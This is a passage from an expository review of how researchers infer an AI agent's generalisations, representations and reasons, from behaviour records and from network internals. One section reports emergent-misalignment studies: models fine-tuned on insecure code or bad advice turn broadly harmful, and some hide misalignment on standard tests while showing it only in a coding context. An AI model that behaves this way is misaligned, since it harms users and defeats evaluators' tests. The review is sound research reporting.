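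Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the agent in several environments narrows the ranges. If the agent learns only that something has changed, but not how, the record rules out nothing. They also show that behaviour can't reveal whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that the outcome would have been just as good for a person from another group. Whatever the agent does, the record fits some model in which the agent believes the decision is perfectly fair. Someone who wants to know whether race was the agent's reason for a decision may therefore need more than a record of its decisions.

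These limits assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and the CoinRun agent shows how easily that assumption fails. If the medical system pursues a private measure of health instead of recovery, an observer who knows nothing about how the two are related can't predict anything. If the observer knows that the private measure is good in at least 90% of recoveries, the ranges are wider but still informative.

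This is consistent with Brown and Young's success. Bellot and colleagues consider every model that fits the record, even those that training is unlikely to produce. Brown and Young had seen what training produced in hundreds of similar agents, which made most of those models improbable but did not rule them out. An engineer who wants a guarantee therefore has to accept the wider ranges.

### Insecure code and bad characters

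For example, in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took large language models that had already been through safety training and trained them further on 6,000 programming requests with sample replies that contained insecure code. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

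The 6,000 examples fit several classes. The model could have learned to write insecure code when someone asks for code, to harm users without telling them, or to reply as a malicious character would. In a control experiment that helps to separate these, Betley and colleagues trained on nearly identical insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misbehaviour then largely disappeared. The models therefore can't have generalised from the code alone. The new requests changed what the reply implied about the assistant's intentions.

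*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, among other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also occurs in newer models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models tested, including GPT-4.1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

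The leading explanation is that the model already had something like a bad character before this training, acquired from the human writing it first learned to predict. The new examples make that character more active, which is a smaller change than learning a special rule about code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this on a model with 14 billion parameters. Using the model from before the training, the researchers identified a small part of its internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Suppressing that part throughout the training reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model, without the bad training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

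"Malicious character" is still only an approximate name for the class. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four models and found that the training strengthened several internal features, related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and getting around safety rules. They also asked whether ordinary human writing on these themes would be enough to cause the effect, and concluded that relevant subject matter isn't sufficient and that the structure of the replies or the phrasing typical of model-written text plays an important part. Someone reading the training data for its meaning could overlook both.

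The class can also depend on the setting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. On the standard questions, these models seemed well behaved whatever the proportions. When a system prompt put them in a programming context, they gave misaligned answers, more often when the mixture had contained more insecure code. The pattern held for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. This is close to a real case of grue, with the programming context in place of the date. "Behaves well" and "behaves well except around code" both fit every answer to the standard questions, and a tester who asked only those questions would have wrongly chosen the first.

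## Finding the class inside the network

When a model's answers fit several classes, a tester can also look for the class inside the network. But two networks with the same generalisation class can work differently. One tile network might detect whether the tile is red and move the beak if it is, while another might store a separate response for each shade. Only the first seems to have an internal variable for red.

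A network's units aren't labelled, so it isn't obvious what makes it true that a network has a variable for some property. Geiger and colleagues propose a test based on *causal abstraction*. Roughly, a network has the variable if a simpler causal model that contains it responds to interventions in the same way as the network.

### One intervention on the same-or-different circuit

Their example is a task that psychologists have used with children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation, which they do if both pairs match or if neither does. People and chimpanzees have succeeded at this, but pigeons haven't. A simple circuit solves it with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1:

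- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
- C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0.

The network with thirty-six weights performs the same task. The first two units in its first layer, which hold x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ with zero in place of any negative number, together correspond to B₁. The last two correspond to B₂ in the same way. If p is the sum of the first two units and q is the sum of the last two, the output is

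|p − q| − 0.99(p + q),

or zero if that is negative. (This takes the last two weights as −0.99, because with +0.99 the network would give the wrong answer when both pairs differ.) An output of zero counts as C = 1, and anything above zero counts as C = 0.

To compare the network with the circuit, an experimenter can use an *interchange intervention*. This means running the network on one input while replacing part of its internal activity with the activity that the same part has on another input. Suppose the input is 1, 1, 0, 1, so that the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The experimenter then copies in the first comparison from a run on 1, 0, 0, 1, where neither pair matches:

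| | B₁ | B₂ | C | First two units | Last two units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 |
| After the intervention | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.00 |

The circuit's answer and the network's both change from 0 to 1, although the network's input still contains a matching first pair. Copying only the first unit would not always work. In a run on 0, 1, 0, 1 that unit holds 0, as it does here, so copying it would leave the network's answer unchanged, while the circuit's answer would still change.

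The most general definition is that of an *exact transformation*:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the circuit and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives the value of every variable at the end of the calculation. τ translates states of the network into states of the circuit, and ω translates interventions. The equation requires that, for every intervention ω covers, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the circuit with it.

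*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation guarantees this agreement but does not show where in the network each of the circuit's variables is. A *constructive abstraction* shows this by giving each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables, with no overlaps, and a rule for reading its value from them. Some low-level variables may be left over, like the four second-layer units here. A constructive abstraction resembles the causal partition of inputs, except that it groups the network's internal states.

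### Rotating the hidden space

This network's comparisons are easy to locate because Geiger and two colleagues set its weights by hand. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the same task and searched it for sets of units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They found none, but the circuit did match the network once they rotated the space of activity in a hidden layer.

A made-up example with two units shows why this helps. Let a be 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for the second pair. Suppose that training has mixed them, so that the units hold

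u = 0.8a − 0.6b and v = 0.6a + 0.8b.

When both pairs match, u is 0.2 and v is 1.4. When only the second pair matches, u is −0.6 and v is 0.8. If an experimenter copies u alone from the second case into the first, the units correspond to a = 0.36 and b = 1.48, and neither value is a possible result of a comparison. But the two units together still encode both comparisons, because a = 0.8u + 0.6v and b = 0.8v − 0.6u. The experimenter can use these equations, which rotate the axes, to calculate a and b, change a to 0, and convert back to u and v.

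Geiger and colleagues call any reversible rewriting of the variables a *translation*. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. Software uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until interchange interventions give the answers the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct answers is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

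Some translations are much stranger than a rotation. Imagine a second circuit that never compares A₃ with A₄ separately. It computes D₁, which is the same as B₁, and then D₂, which gives the final answer directly from all four inputs. We can still recover B₂, because it is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so we can translate the second circuit into the first. But to set B₁ to 0 in the second circuit, an experimenter has to fix D₁ at 0 and also rewire D₂ so that it is 1 exactly when the last two inputs differ. Many people would deny that a circuit that needs this rewiring really compares A₃ with A₄.

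### When a state represents a property

To say that the beak moved because the network took the tile to be red, we need a state that represents red. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions, which Harding summarised in 2023, for an internal state to represent a property in a task:

1. *Information*: the state carries information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
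3. *Misrepresentation*: the state could represent the property wrongly.

B₂ meets all three conditions. Its value normally depends on whether the last two objects match, and the final answer depends on its value. If someone sets it to 0 when the objects match, it has the wrong value and the circuit gives the wrong answer. A tile network would meet the first two conditions for red if one of its states differed between red and other tiles, and if copying that state from a run on a scarlet tile into a run on a cyan tile made the beak move. None of this requires a training history, so a chance duplicate could have the same representations as the original, contrary to Dretske's view.

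The third condition is harder to meet without an experimenter's help. Suppose the objects come in ten shapes, giving 100 possible ordered pairs, and a trained network treats 99 of them as the circuit does. The exception is a square followed by a diamond. This pair puts the network in the state it normally has when two objects match, and the network then gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the network has mistaken the square and the diamond for a matching pair.

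But we can replace B₂ with a variable for "the objects match, or they are a square followed by a diamond", and the network fits the resulting circuit on all 100 pairs. By the strict definition, it implements this longer circuit and not the simple one, and under the longer circuit the state was correct. This is Fodor's disjunction problem inside the network. We can call the response a mistake only if we prefer the simpler abstraction even though it fits less well. Similarly, when the car brakes for a shadow, its motivating reason is a supposed pedestrian only if we attribute to it a state for pedestrians and not one for "pedestrians or shadows like this".

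Geiger and colleagues suggest two grounds for this preference. The first is that a larger system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, moving the network towards the simple circuit. This can happen during training, but not once the policy is frozen. The second is that simple algorithms may predict behaviour better. That is plausible when nobody knows where the exceptions are, but once someone has found the square and the diamond, the longer circuit better predicts the network's response to them.

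### Every network, every algorithm

Causal abstraction also faces a more general problem, which began as a puzzle about physical objects. Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, a claim that something performs a computation becomes trivial. Many philosophers thought the solution was to require a match in causal structure, part by part and under intervention. Causal abstraction requires just this. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it is not enough. They make five assumptions:

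1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts and all digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order, with a unit to spare in each.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

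If these fairly mild assumptions hold, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network under some translation, provided we consider only interventions that copy in values produced by actual inputs. The researchers also prove that the second assumption holds almost surely for a transformer, the usual design for language models, with random weights and exact arithmetic.

The proof constructs the translation one layer at a time. Each input produces its own pattern of activity, so a complicated enough mapping can turn every pattern into new variables, each of which identifies the whole input. Any variable in the algorithm can then be calculated from any one of these new variables. An interchange intervention combines variables from different inputs, and most such combinations never occur in an ordinary run. For those that never occur, the mapping can in effect act as a lookup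 table, sending each one to an unused pattern of activity that makes the network produce the answer the algorithm requires. By the third assumption, such patterns exist.

Two different algorithms can describe a tile network's behaviour. One checks whether the tile is red and pecks if it is. The other checks whether the tile is scarlet, then whether it is any other shade of red, and pecks in either case. They give the same answers, so under the theorem's assumptions both are abstractions of the same network. "The network has a variable for red" and "the network has a variable for scarlet" are then both true, but we learn nothing from either that we couldn't learn by watching the pecking. The generalisation class is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on anything inside the network, but the further claim that the network uses the class to decide what to do becomes trivial.

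### What the mappings found in practice

The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore looked for mappings in small networks that performed the same-or-different task with over 99% accuracy. They compared three kinds of mapping: one that used sets of units unchanged, one that could rotate the space, and a non-linear one that was itself a small reversible neural network.

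Using the units unchanged generally gave the worst results. With rotations, the two comparisons were easy to find in the early layers but much harder in the third, which seems to show where the network makes them. With the non-linear mapping, this difference disappeared, and accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The non-linear mapping even exceeded 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

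All three kinds of mapping failed for one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and works out the answer from there. Accuracy stayed at about 50%. Further tests suggested that the first object was recoverable from the network's activity but that the mapping was too small to use it. Geiger and colleagues say that Sutter's team could not learn the required interventions even with reversible networks of several layers, but that seems to be true only of this algorithm, not the other two.

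The second task used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the non-linear mapping matched the algorithm to models of all sizes. The match was perfect when the models' weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping matched it to the algorithm nearly perfectly from the start. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

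These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model has no method for deciding who receives the mango, so the mapping must have supplied it. In another experiment, the mapping had low accuracy when the researchers tested it on names it had not been trained on.

### Which mappings to allow

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the result and say that a network does implement every algorithm the theorem covers, because the mapping gives an experimenter complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. They add that such a claim need not explain much. But the control seems to come from the experimenter's mapping rather than from the network. Someone with a list of which activity produces which output could make an untrained network appear to follow any algorithm, just as a puppeteer can make a puppet appear to play chess.

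Most researchers allow only linear mappings, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones, as in a rotation. One reason is that a network's next layer also starts by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use information stored this way. Linear mappings have worked for arithmetic, factual recall, grammar and other tasks. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear mapping, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information non-linearly. These networks use the direction of their activity to encode which symbol occurred and its size to encode the symbol's position in the sequence. Sutter's team is less confident about language models, citing evidence that these models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Linear mappings would miss any non-linear variables,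 but without some restriction researchers can find whatever variable they look for.

Linear mappings can also find things that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical English language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject. No connection leads out of the neuron, so it affects nothing. Another variable in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

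Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the verb variable is −1 for both. The model writes "is" when the verb variable is below zero and "are" when it is above. A linear mapping can treat the diagonal between the gender neuron and the verb variable as a single variable. Copying its value from one sentence into another changes both quantities by half the sum of their differences between the sentences. From "the woman" to "the man", those differences are 4 and 0, so the verb variable rises by 2, from −1 to 1. The model then writes "are", and the subject's gender seems to control the verb.

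Running the model unaltered would reveal this illusion, because the model also writes "is" after "the woman", but it would not reveal that a neuron for redness is unused in a network that moves its beak for the same tiles by some other route. The researchers report such *parasite features* in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that responding to interventions as an algorithm does is necessary but not sufficient for really using a feature. The follow-up to the triviality result has therefore weakened the most common defence against that result.

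Another defence is to allow only groupings that mark real divisions in nature. This would exclude the lookup mapping, but it needs a standard of naturalness. The manipulations that interventionists care about can't provide one, because the lookup mapping allows them all. A grouping can also be natural without being relevant to how the system works, as with Rubenstein's pigeon and the special photons.

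Some philosophers would instead establish what the network's states represent before asking what it computes. We could use Dretske's account for this, since an untrained network has no state that learning has recruited, and a mapping could not give it one. But we would then face the difficulties of his account, including Stich's doubt that we can use it to choose between rival contents. The three conditions for representation aren't enough on their own, because we can apply them only after a mapping has picked out a state. If mappings are unrestricted, we can find a state that meets the first two conditions for almost anything.

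### Testing the variable on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues consider prediction the most important test. Suppose a child has learned the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If she solves it by making two comparisons and then comparing the results, she should also manage with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell "up" from "down". If she fails, she learned something narrower than "same". Similarly, a variable found in a network must take the right value on inputs that weren't used to find it. The mapping that did very well on the old names but failed on new ones does not pass this test.

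*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such variables predict a model's behaviour, mostly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In one of the five tasks, the model had to judge whether an item's price lay between two others. On familiar inputs, the researchers used rotations to locate the variables of a known algorithm. They then changed a detail of the inputs that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency.

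For each new input, they copied the variable's value into runs on familiar inputs that the model had answered correctly. They then checked whether these runs gave the answers that the algorithm implies. If they did, the model was apparently using its usual method, and the researchers predicted that its answer to the new input would be right. The alternatives included the model's own confidence and a classifier trained on its internal activity without regard to what the activity does. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5:

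| Change to the input | Model's accuracy before and after | Score using the causal variable | Best score using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in a different currency | 96%, 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Names in a different language | 98%, 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Distracting text in multiple-choice questions | 65%, 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Longer prompts in an instruction-following task | 97%, 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 |

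The method scored highest on eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller or absent on familiar inputs. It worked best where the researchers knew the algorithm well. They knew only a small part of the algorithm for multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to algebra.

Huang and colleagues also found that some representations in early layers passed nearly all the interchange tests but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Prediction is therefore a separate test from the match under intervention, and they suggest using it to choose between variables that match equally well. They did not try non-linear mappings or parasite features, so their results don't show that the test would reject every spurious variable.

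Their method predicts whether the model will be right, which requires a known algorithm and a known right answer. For an opaque policy we may have neither, but we can still compare a variable with what the policy does. Suppose we find a variable in the r − g − b policy that separates scarlet and crimson from green and cyan, and label it "red". The variable puts the orange tile with scarlet, and the beak moves, so the variable matches the policy's behaviour even though "red" is the wrong name for it.

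## Inferring an opaque policy's reasons from tests and internals

An engineer who has found a network's variable for red may still not know why the agent acts as it does. A car that brakes at red signs might be responding to the sign or to the traffic beyond it, and it might or might not be braking to avoid a crash. Several research groups have proposed procedures for inferring a reason, an intention or a cause from an opaque policy. Some use only behaviour, while others use the network's internal activity. A language model can also output reasons for its own behaviour, but these need to be checked too.

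### When the outcome is certain anyway

Ward and colleagues (2024) propose a formal test of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Someone who acts in order to bring about an outcome has less cause to act if the outcome will happen anyway. So an agent with policy π intends an outcome if some alternative policy π′ would be at least as good once that outcome is certain:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcome as it would be under π]

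Here U is the agent's utility and E is the expected value.

The woman who vacuums early shows why the test has to consider sets of outcomes. Suppose a clean house is worth 3 to her, annoying the neighbour is worth 2, and the effort costs her 1:

| What will happen anyway | Value of vacuuming | Value of staying in bed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 4 | 0 |
| The house gets clean | 4 | 3 |
| The neighbour gets annoyed | 4 | 2 |
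| Both | 4 | 5 |

Neither outcome passes the test by itself, because the other still gives her enough reason to get up. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good, and every outcome in that set counts as intended. The noise also wakes her cat, but she doesn't care whether it wakes. The set meets this condition without including the cat waking, so waking it is a side effect. A record of her mornings could not show this, because the cat wakes up every time.

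Nobody can read an opaque policy's utilities from its parameters, but an experimenter can guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues support their definition of intention with worked examples and formal results, and use it to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour.

The test only works if the agent can detect that the outcome is certain and adjust its behaviour. A frozen policy may never have met such a situation in training. If an experimenter gave the CoinRun agent the coin at the start of a level, it would probably still run to the end. That would fit the earlier finding that it wasn't running for the coin, but an agent that was running for the coin might do the same if it couldn't detect that it already had it. The experimenter also has to think of the right outcome to test.

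### Policy graphs

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, need only a record of situations and actions. They don't use the network, its reward or any knowledge of how its developers built it. The procedure has five steps:

1. A person chooses a few statements for describing situations, such as "the agent is holding soup". All situations with the same description become one node of a graph.
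2. Software counts how often the agent takes each action at each node, and which node follows.
3. The person proposes desires. Each desire consists of some nodes and the action that would fulfil the desire there, such as handing over soup at the serving hatch.
4. For every node, the software calculates the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. This probability is the strength of the intention.
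5. If it exceeds a threshold that the person has set, the agent counts as intending to fulfil the desire.

To explain a single action, the software works out how much the action raises this probability.

The researchers tried this on Overcooked, a video game in which two agents make and deliver onion soup. They recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and proposed three kinds of desire: to start a soup, to add to one and to serve one. With a threshold of 0.5, the method attributed an intention to one agent 77% of the time, and the agent had a 91% chance of fulfilling it. In another kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving seemed idle for long periods, and the method could attribute an intention to them only about 15% of the time. An agent that acted at random was also likely to fulfil the intentions attributed to it, but those attributions covered less than 0.1% of its time. Judging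 an explanation therefore requires both how often the method attributes an intention and how likely the agent is to fulfil it.

The gaps were informative too. One agent, trained to work with a partner that imitated people, never reached a situation in which it could fulfil any of the desires. Its training had failed, but this didn't show in the pair's score because the partner did all the work. In a different kitchen, the same kind of agent went 80 steps with no attributable intention. Both pots were full of soup, and the agent needed a plate, but its partner kept passing it onions. Later the agent stood at the hatch with soup in its hands and kept trying to pick up an onion. The researchers suspect that it had learned to keep the counter clear, a desire they hadn't thought to propose.

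The results depend heavily on the descriptions in step 1. One check is to use the graph to play the game, choosing actions with the frequencies it has recorded. In one kitchen, a graph that left out the partner's position averaged zero points, compared with about 108 for the agent. A graph that included the partner's position did about as well as the agent. The two graphs' intention scores hardly differed, so an explanation can score well on intentions while leaving out something the agent's success depends on.

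Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues show a related problem with an invented agent at a traffic light. It goes up on green, goes left on yellow, and picks at random between left, right and down on red. Going up earns a reward on green and a penalty on red, and the other moves earn neither. The agent has three generalisation classes, but suppose the observer may use only two descriptions. "Green or not" preserves the fact that the agent always goes up on green. "Red or not" loses that fact because it groups green with yellow. Yet "red or not" scores better on a standard measure, the average uncertainty about the agent's next action, at 0.71 against 0.89, because green is rare and mistakes about it barely affect the average.

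The method explains a single action by how much it raises the probability of fulfilment. If an agent always takes the same action at a node, this increase averages exactly zero, because the node's value already assumes that the agent will take that action. The software can then only report how often the action happened to raise the probability. The method also can't estimate what would have followed from an action the agent never took, so it is poorly suited to "why not?" questions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add that suitable descriptions are hard to find when the agent receives images.

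### Pushing the actions and measuring the reward

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, intervene on a trained policy by adding a small random push to each action it chooses before the action takes effect. They record what happens over each whole episode, including the total reward. From many such episodes, software learns a causal model with two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y.

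The software has to learn two translations. One calculates Z from all the situations and actions in an episode, and the other converts the pushes into a single intervention on Z. As with causal abstraction, the small model should respond to interventions as the real system does. Suppose each unit of extra braking adds 3 to a car's reward in the first second and 1 in the next. One extra unit in the first second then has the same effect as three in the next, so the small model represents both as the same intervention, of size 3. This groups pushes by their effects, much as the causal partition groups images.

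The answer here can be unique, whereas unrestricted mappings let researchers find any algorithm they like in a network. Kekić and colleagues prove that there is at most one exact summary, apart from the choice of scale and zero point, if noise simply adds to each variable, Z has some effect on the reward, and the noise meets a further mathematical condition. In ten artificial systems with nine possible causes each, the software found the summary the researchers had built in. Real tasks need not have an exact summary, so for them the software looks for the best approximation.

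They also explained two policies that had learned to swing a pendulum upright. The first received more reward when it swung the pendulum clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. The second often let the pendulum swing past the top and all the way round. The method indicated that turning it harder in one direction near the end would have helped, and the recorded episodes confirmed this.

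The hardest test was a simulated robot arm with eight artificial muscles that returned table tennis balls. The arm received a high reward when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as the ball arrived, and a low reward when it swung forward too early. It had the most trouble with balls near the net or the outer edge of the table. The researchers checked this against the positions of 400 missed balls, which were more often above the racket than below it and more often on the outer side.

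These findings explain why a policy succeeds or fails, not the reasons for which it acts. Turning the pendulum harder would have earned more reward, which was a normative reason to do it. But the policy didn't do it, so the extra reward can't have been its motivating reason for anything. The experimenters also change the policy's actions rather than its inputs, so the results don't directly show which input features it responds to.

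To keep the results readable, Kekić and colleagues make Z a sum of separate contributions from each variable at each moment. Such a sum can't represent an early swing being bad only for high balls. They note that images would need further processing and that policies that choose from a fixed set of actions would need a different kind of push.

### Neurons as reasons for belief

Methods that examine the network's internals can look more directly for what the policy responds to. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) use a theory that Leitgeb had developed for *epistemic* reasons, which are reasons to believe something rather than to do something. Black clouds are a reason to believe it will rain, and a weather forecast may be another. One reason can support several beliefs with different strengths, and separate reasons combine somewhat like physical forces.

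Leitgeb's theory starts from axioms about how reasons support propositions, how they combine and how they change a rational person's beliefs. The axioms fix the mathematics completely except for a constant. In the resulting model, there is a finite list of possible situations. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true, and a reason is a list of numbers, one for each situation. If x is the number for a situation, then accepting the reason multiplies the probability of that situation by eˣ, after which all the probabilities are rescaled so that they add up to 1. The strength with which the reason supports a proposition A is

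½ ln(odds of A afterwards / odds of A beforehand).

A negative strength means that the reason counts against A.

Hornischer and Leitgeb treat a neuron as a reason by running the network on every situation in the list and recording the neuron's activation each time. This list of activations is the neuron's *reasons vector*. For a group of neurons, they add the vectors together. The method requires no further training, so it takes less compute than techniques that train a second network to interpret the first.

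The policy r − g − b can serve as an example, with its score as the neuron and four equally likely tiles as the situations:

| Tile | Activation x | eˣ | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | 0.86 | 2.36 | 0.52 |
| Crimson | 0.54 | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| Green | −1.00 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Cyan | −2.00 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The odds that the tile is red rise from 1 to about 8.1, so the neuron supports "the tile is red" with strength ½ ln 8.1, or 1.05. It supports "the tile is scarlet" with a strength of only 0.58, which seems to be the ordering Yablo would want. But of all propositions about these tiles, it most strongly supports "the tile is not cyan", at 1.20. Cyan's score is far below zero, and the strength reflects how far, even though that makes no difference to whether the beak moves. The most strongly supported proposition is therefore not always the generalisation class. Hornischer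 and Leitgeb also allow a simpler reading, on which a neuron represents the set of situations where its activation is positive. In this example, that set is exactly the red tiles.

They first applied the method to LeNet, a network for reading handwritten digits, using 1,024 images from outside its training data. Neurons in the early layers only weakly supported or opposed propositions such as "this is a 3", while those in later layers did so strongly. Each output neuron strongly supported its own digit and opposed the others. They then searched the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for neurons that support "this film review is positive" or "this film review is negative".

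To find out whether the network uses these neurons as their vectors suggest, the researchers changed the activations and ran the rest of the network:

| Network | Neurons that most affect the result | Intended result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | The 20 that most oppose the digit shown | Any other digit | 100%, except for images of a 1 |
| LeNet | The 20 that most support a digit not shown | That digit | About 60%, except for 3, 4 and 9 |
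| Language model | The 5 that most support "positive" | "Negative" instead of "positive" | 97.9% |
| Language model | The 5 that most support "negative" | "Positive" instead of "negative" | 98.6% |

The experimenters also took the five neurons in the language model that most opposed the original answer and set each to its average activation. They did this only for the 91.2% of reviews that the model had classified correctly beforehand.

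The second row of the table is the most convincing because the change has to produce a particular one of nine wrong digits. As Hornischer and Leitgeb point out, disrupting an answer is much easier than producing a chosen one. The model's reviews have only two possible answers, so anything that disrupts "positive" will produce "negative".

The changes are also large. In the second row, the new activation is the neuron's average minus five times its current value. A neuron with an average of 0.5 and a current value of −2 would be set to 10.5, which may be far outside its normal range. Making equally large changes to randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the success comes from picking the right ones.

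These interventions are needed because a reasons vector alone can't show that the network uses a neuron. The previous section described a hypothetical neuron whose activation is 2 for "the woman" and −2 for "the man", but which has no outgoing connections. If both subjects are equally common, this neuron supports "the subject is a woman" with strength 2. Its activation would give an observer good reason to believe that the subject is a woman, but it couldn't be the model's reason for writing anything, because the neuron doesn't affect the output.

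Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a copy of LeNet to give its output neurons stronger support for the right digits. This raised the success rate in the harder test to between 60% and 80% for every digit. It also made the network more resistant to images altered to fool it. Under the heavier of two reported attacks, the network got 44.6% right, compared with 27.1% for an ordinary copy. A different version of the extra training improved the intervention results even more but didn't make the network more resistant.

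### Whether a named concept carries the effect

An engineer may want an explanation in terms of a fixed list of human categories, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft. Some systems provide this with an extra network that labels the situation before the system chooses an action. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* that these labels can be accurate and still have little effect on the action.

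Their own system keeps most of a trained policy frozen and replaces its final stage with two new parts. The first computes a list of numbers for each named concept, which should be near zero when the concept is absent. The second works out the action from these lists alone. Training rewards the system for copying the original policy's actions and for labelling concepts correctly. It also pushes the system towards three causal properties:

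- Changing the list for an absent concept should not change the action.
- The concepts that are present should be enough to produce the right action.
- The contributions of the separate concepts should add up to the total.

To measure the result, the researchers compare similar situations that differ in one concept. For example, an aircraft following another might switch from climbing to diving while staying in "lead pursuit", which means aiming ahead of its target. "Lag pursuit", aiming behind the target, is absent throughout, so its list of numbers should contribute nothing to the change in the controls. The researchers swap the lists between the two situations, one concept at a time, and record how far each swap moves the controls. They then calculate what share of the movement comes from concepts that are present:

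| Task | Concepts present | New system | Same design without the causal training | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following an aircraft | 2 of 4 | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving round a track | 1 of 3 | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Naming bird species | Some of 112 | Not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

In the first two tasks, the earlier system did no better than if its effects had been spread evenly over all the concepts. In the aircraft task, it still correctly identified the type of pursuit 91.2% of the time and climbing or diving 98.2% of the time, so someone who checked only the labels would have trusted the explanations. For the birds, Rountree and colleagues used a simpler measure, setting each concept to "absent" in turn.

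Most of the improvement came from the design, and the causal training added a few percentage points. The system is sensitive to errors in its training labels. In a separate set of runs, making 10% of the labels wrong cut the share for the aircraft from 97.3% to 71.6%, but hardly changed the system's accuracy at naming concepts. Removing one of the four aircraft concepts left a share between 79.9% and 94.6%, depending on the concept removed.

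The measurement explains the new system, which may not behave like the policy an engineer started with. On the race track, the new system's average squared error in copying the original actions was about 28 times that of the earlier system, although both got round the track. Rountree and colleagues claim only that the concepts affect the output within their system, not that they have traced the effect of the input on the output. We would need to trace that effect to find the original policy's generalisation classes.

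### Plans inside a game-playing agent

The concepts in these systems describe the present situation. An agent that acts to achieve something later might also have internal states that represent what it is going to do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) looks for such states in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its developers gave it no explicit model of the game and no procedure for searching through possible moves.

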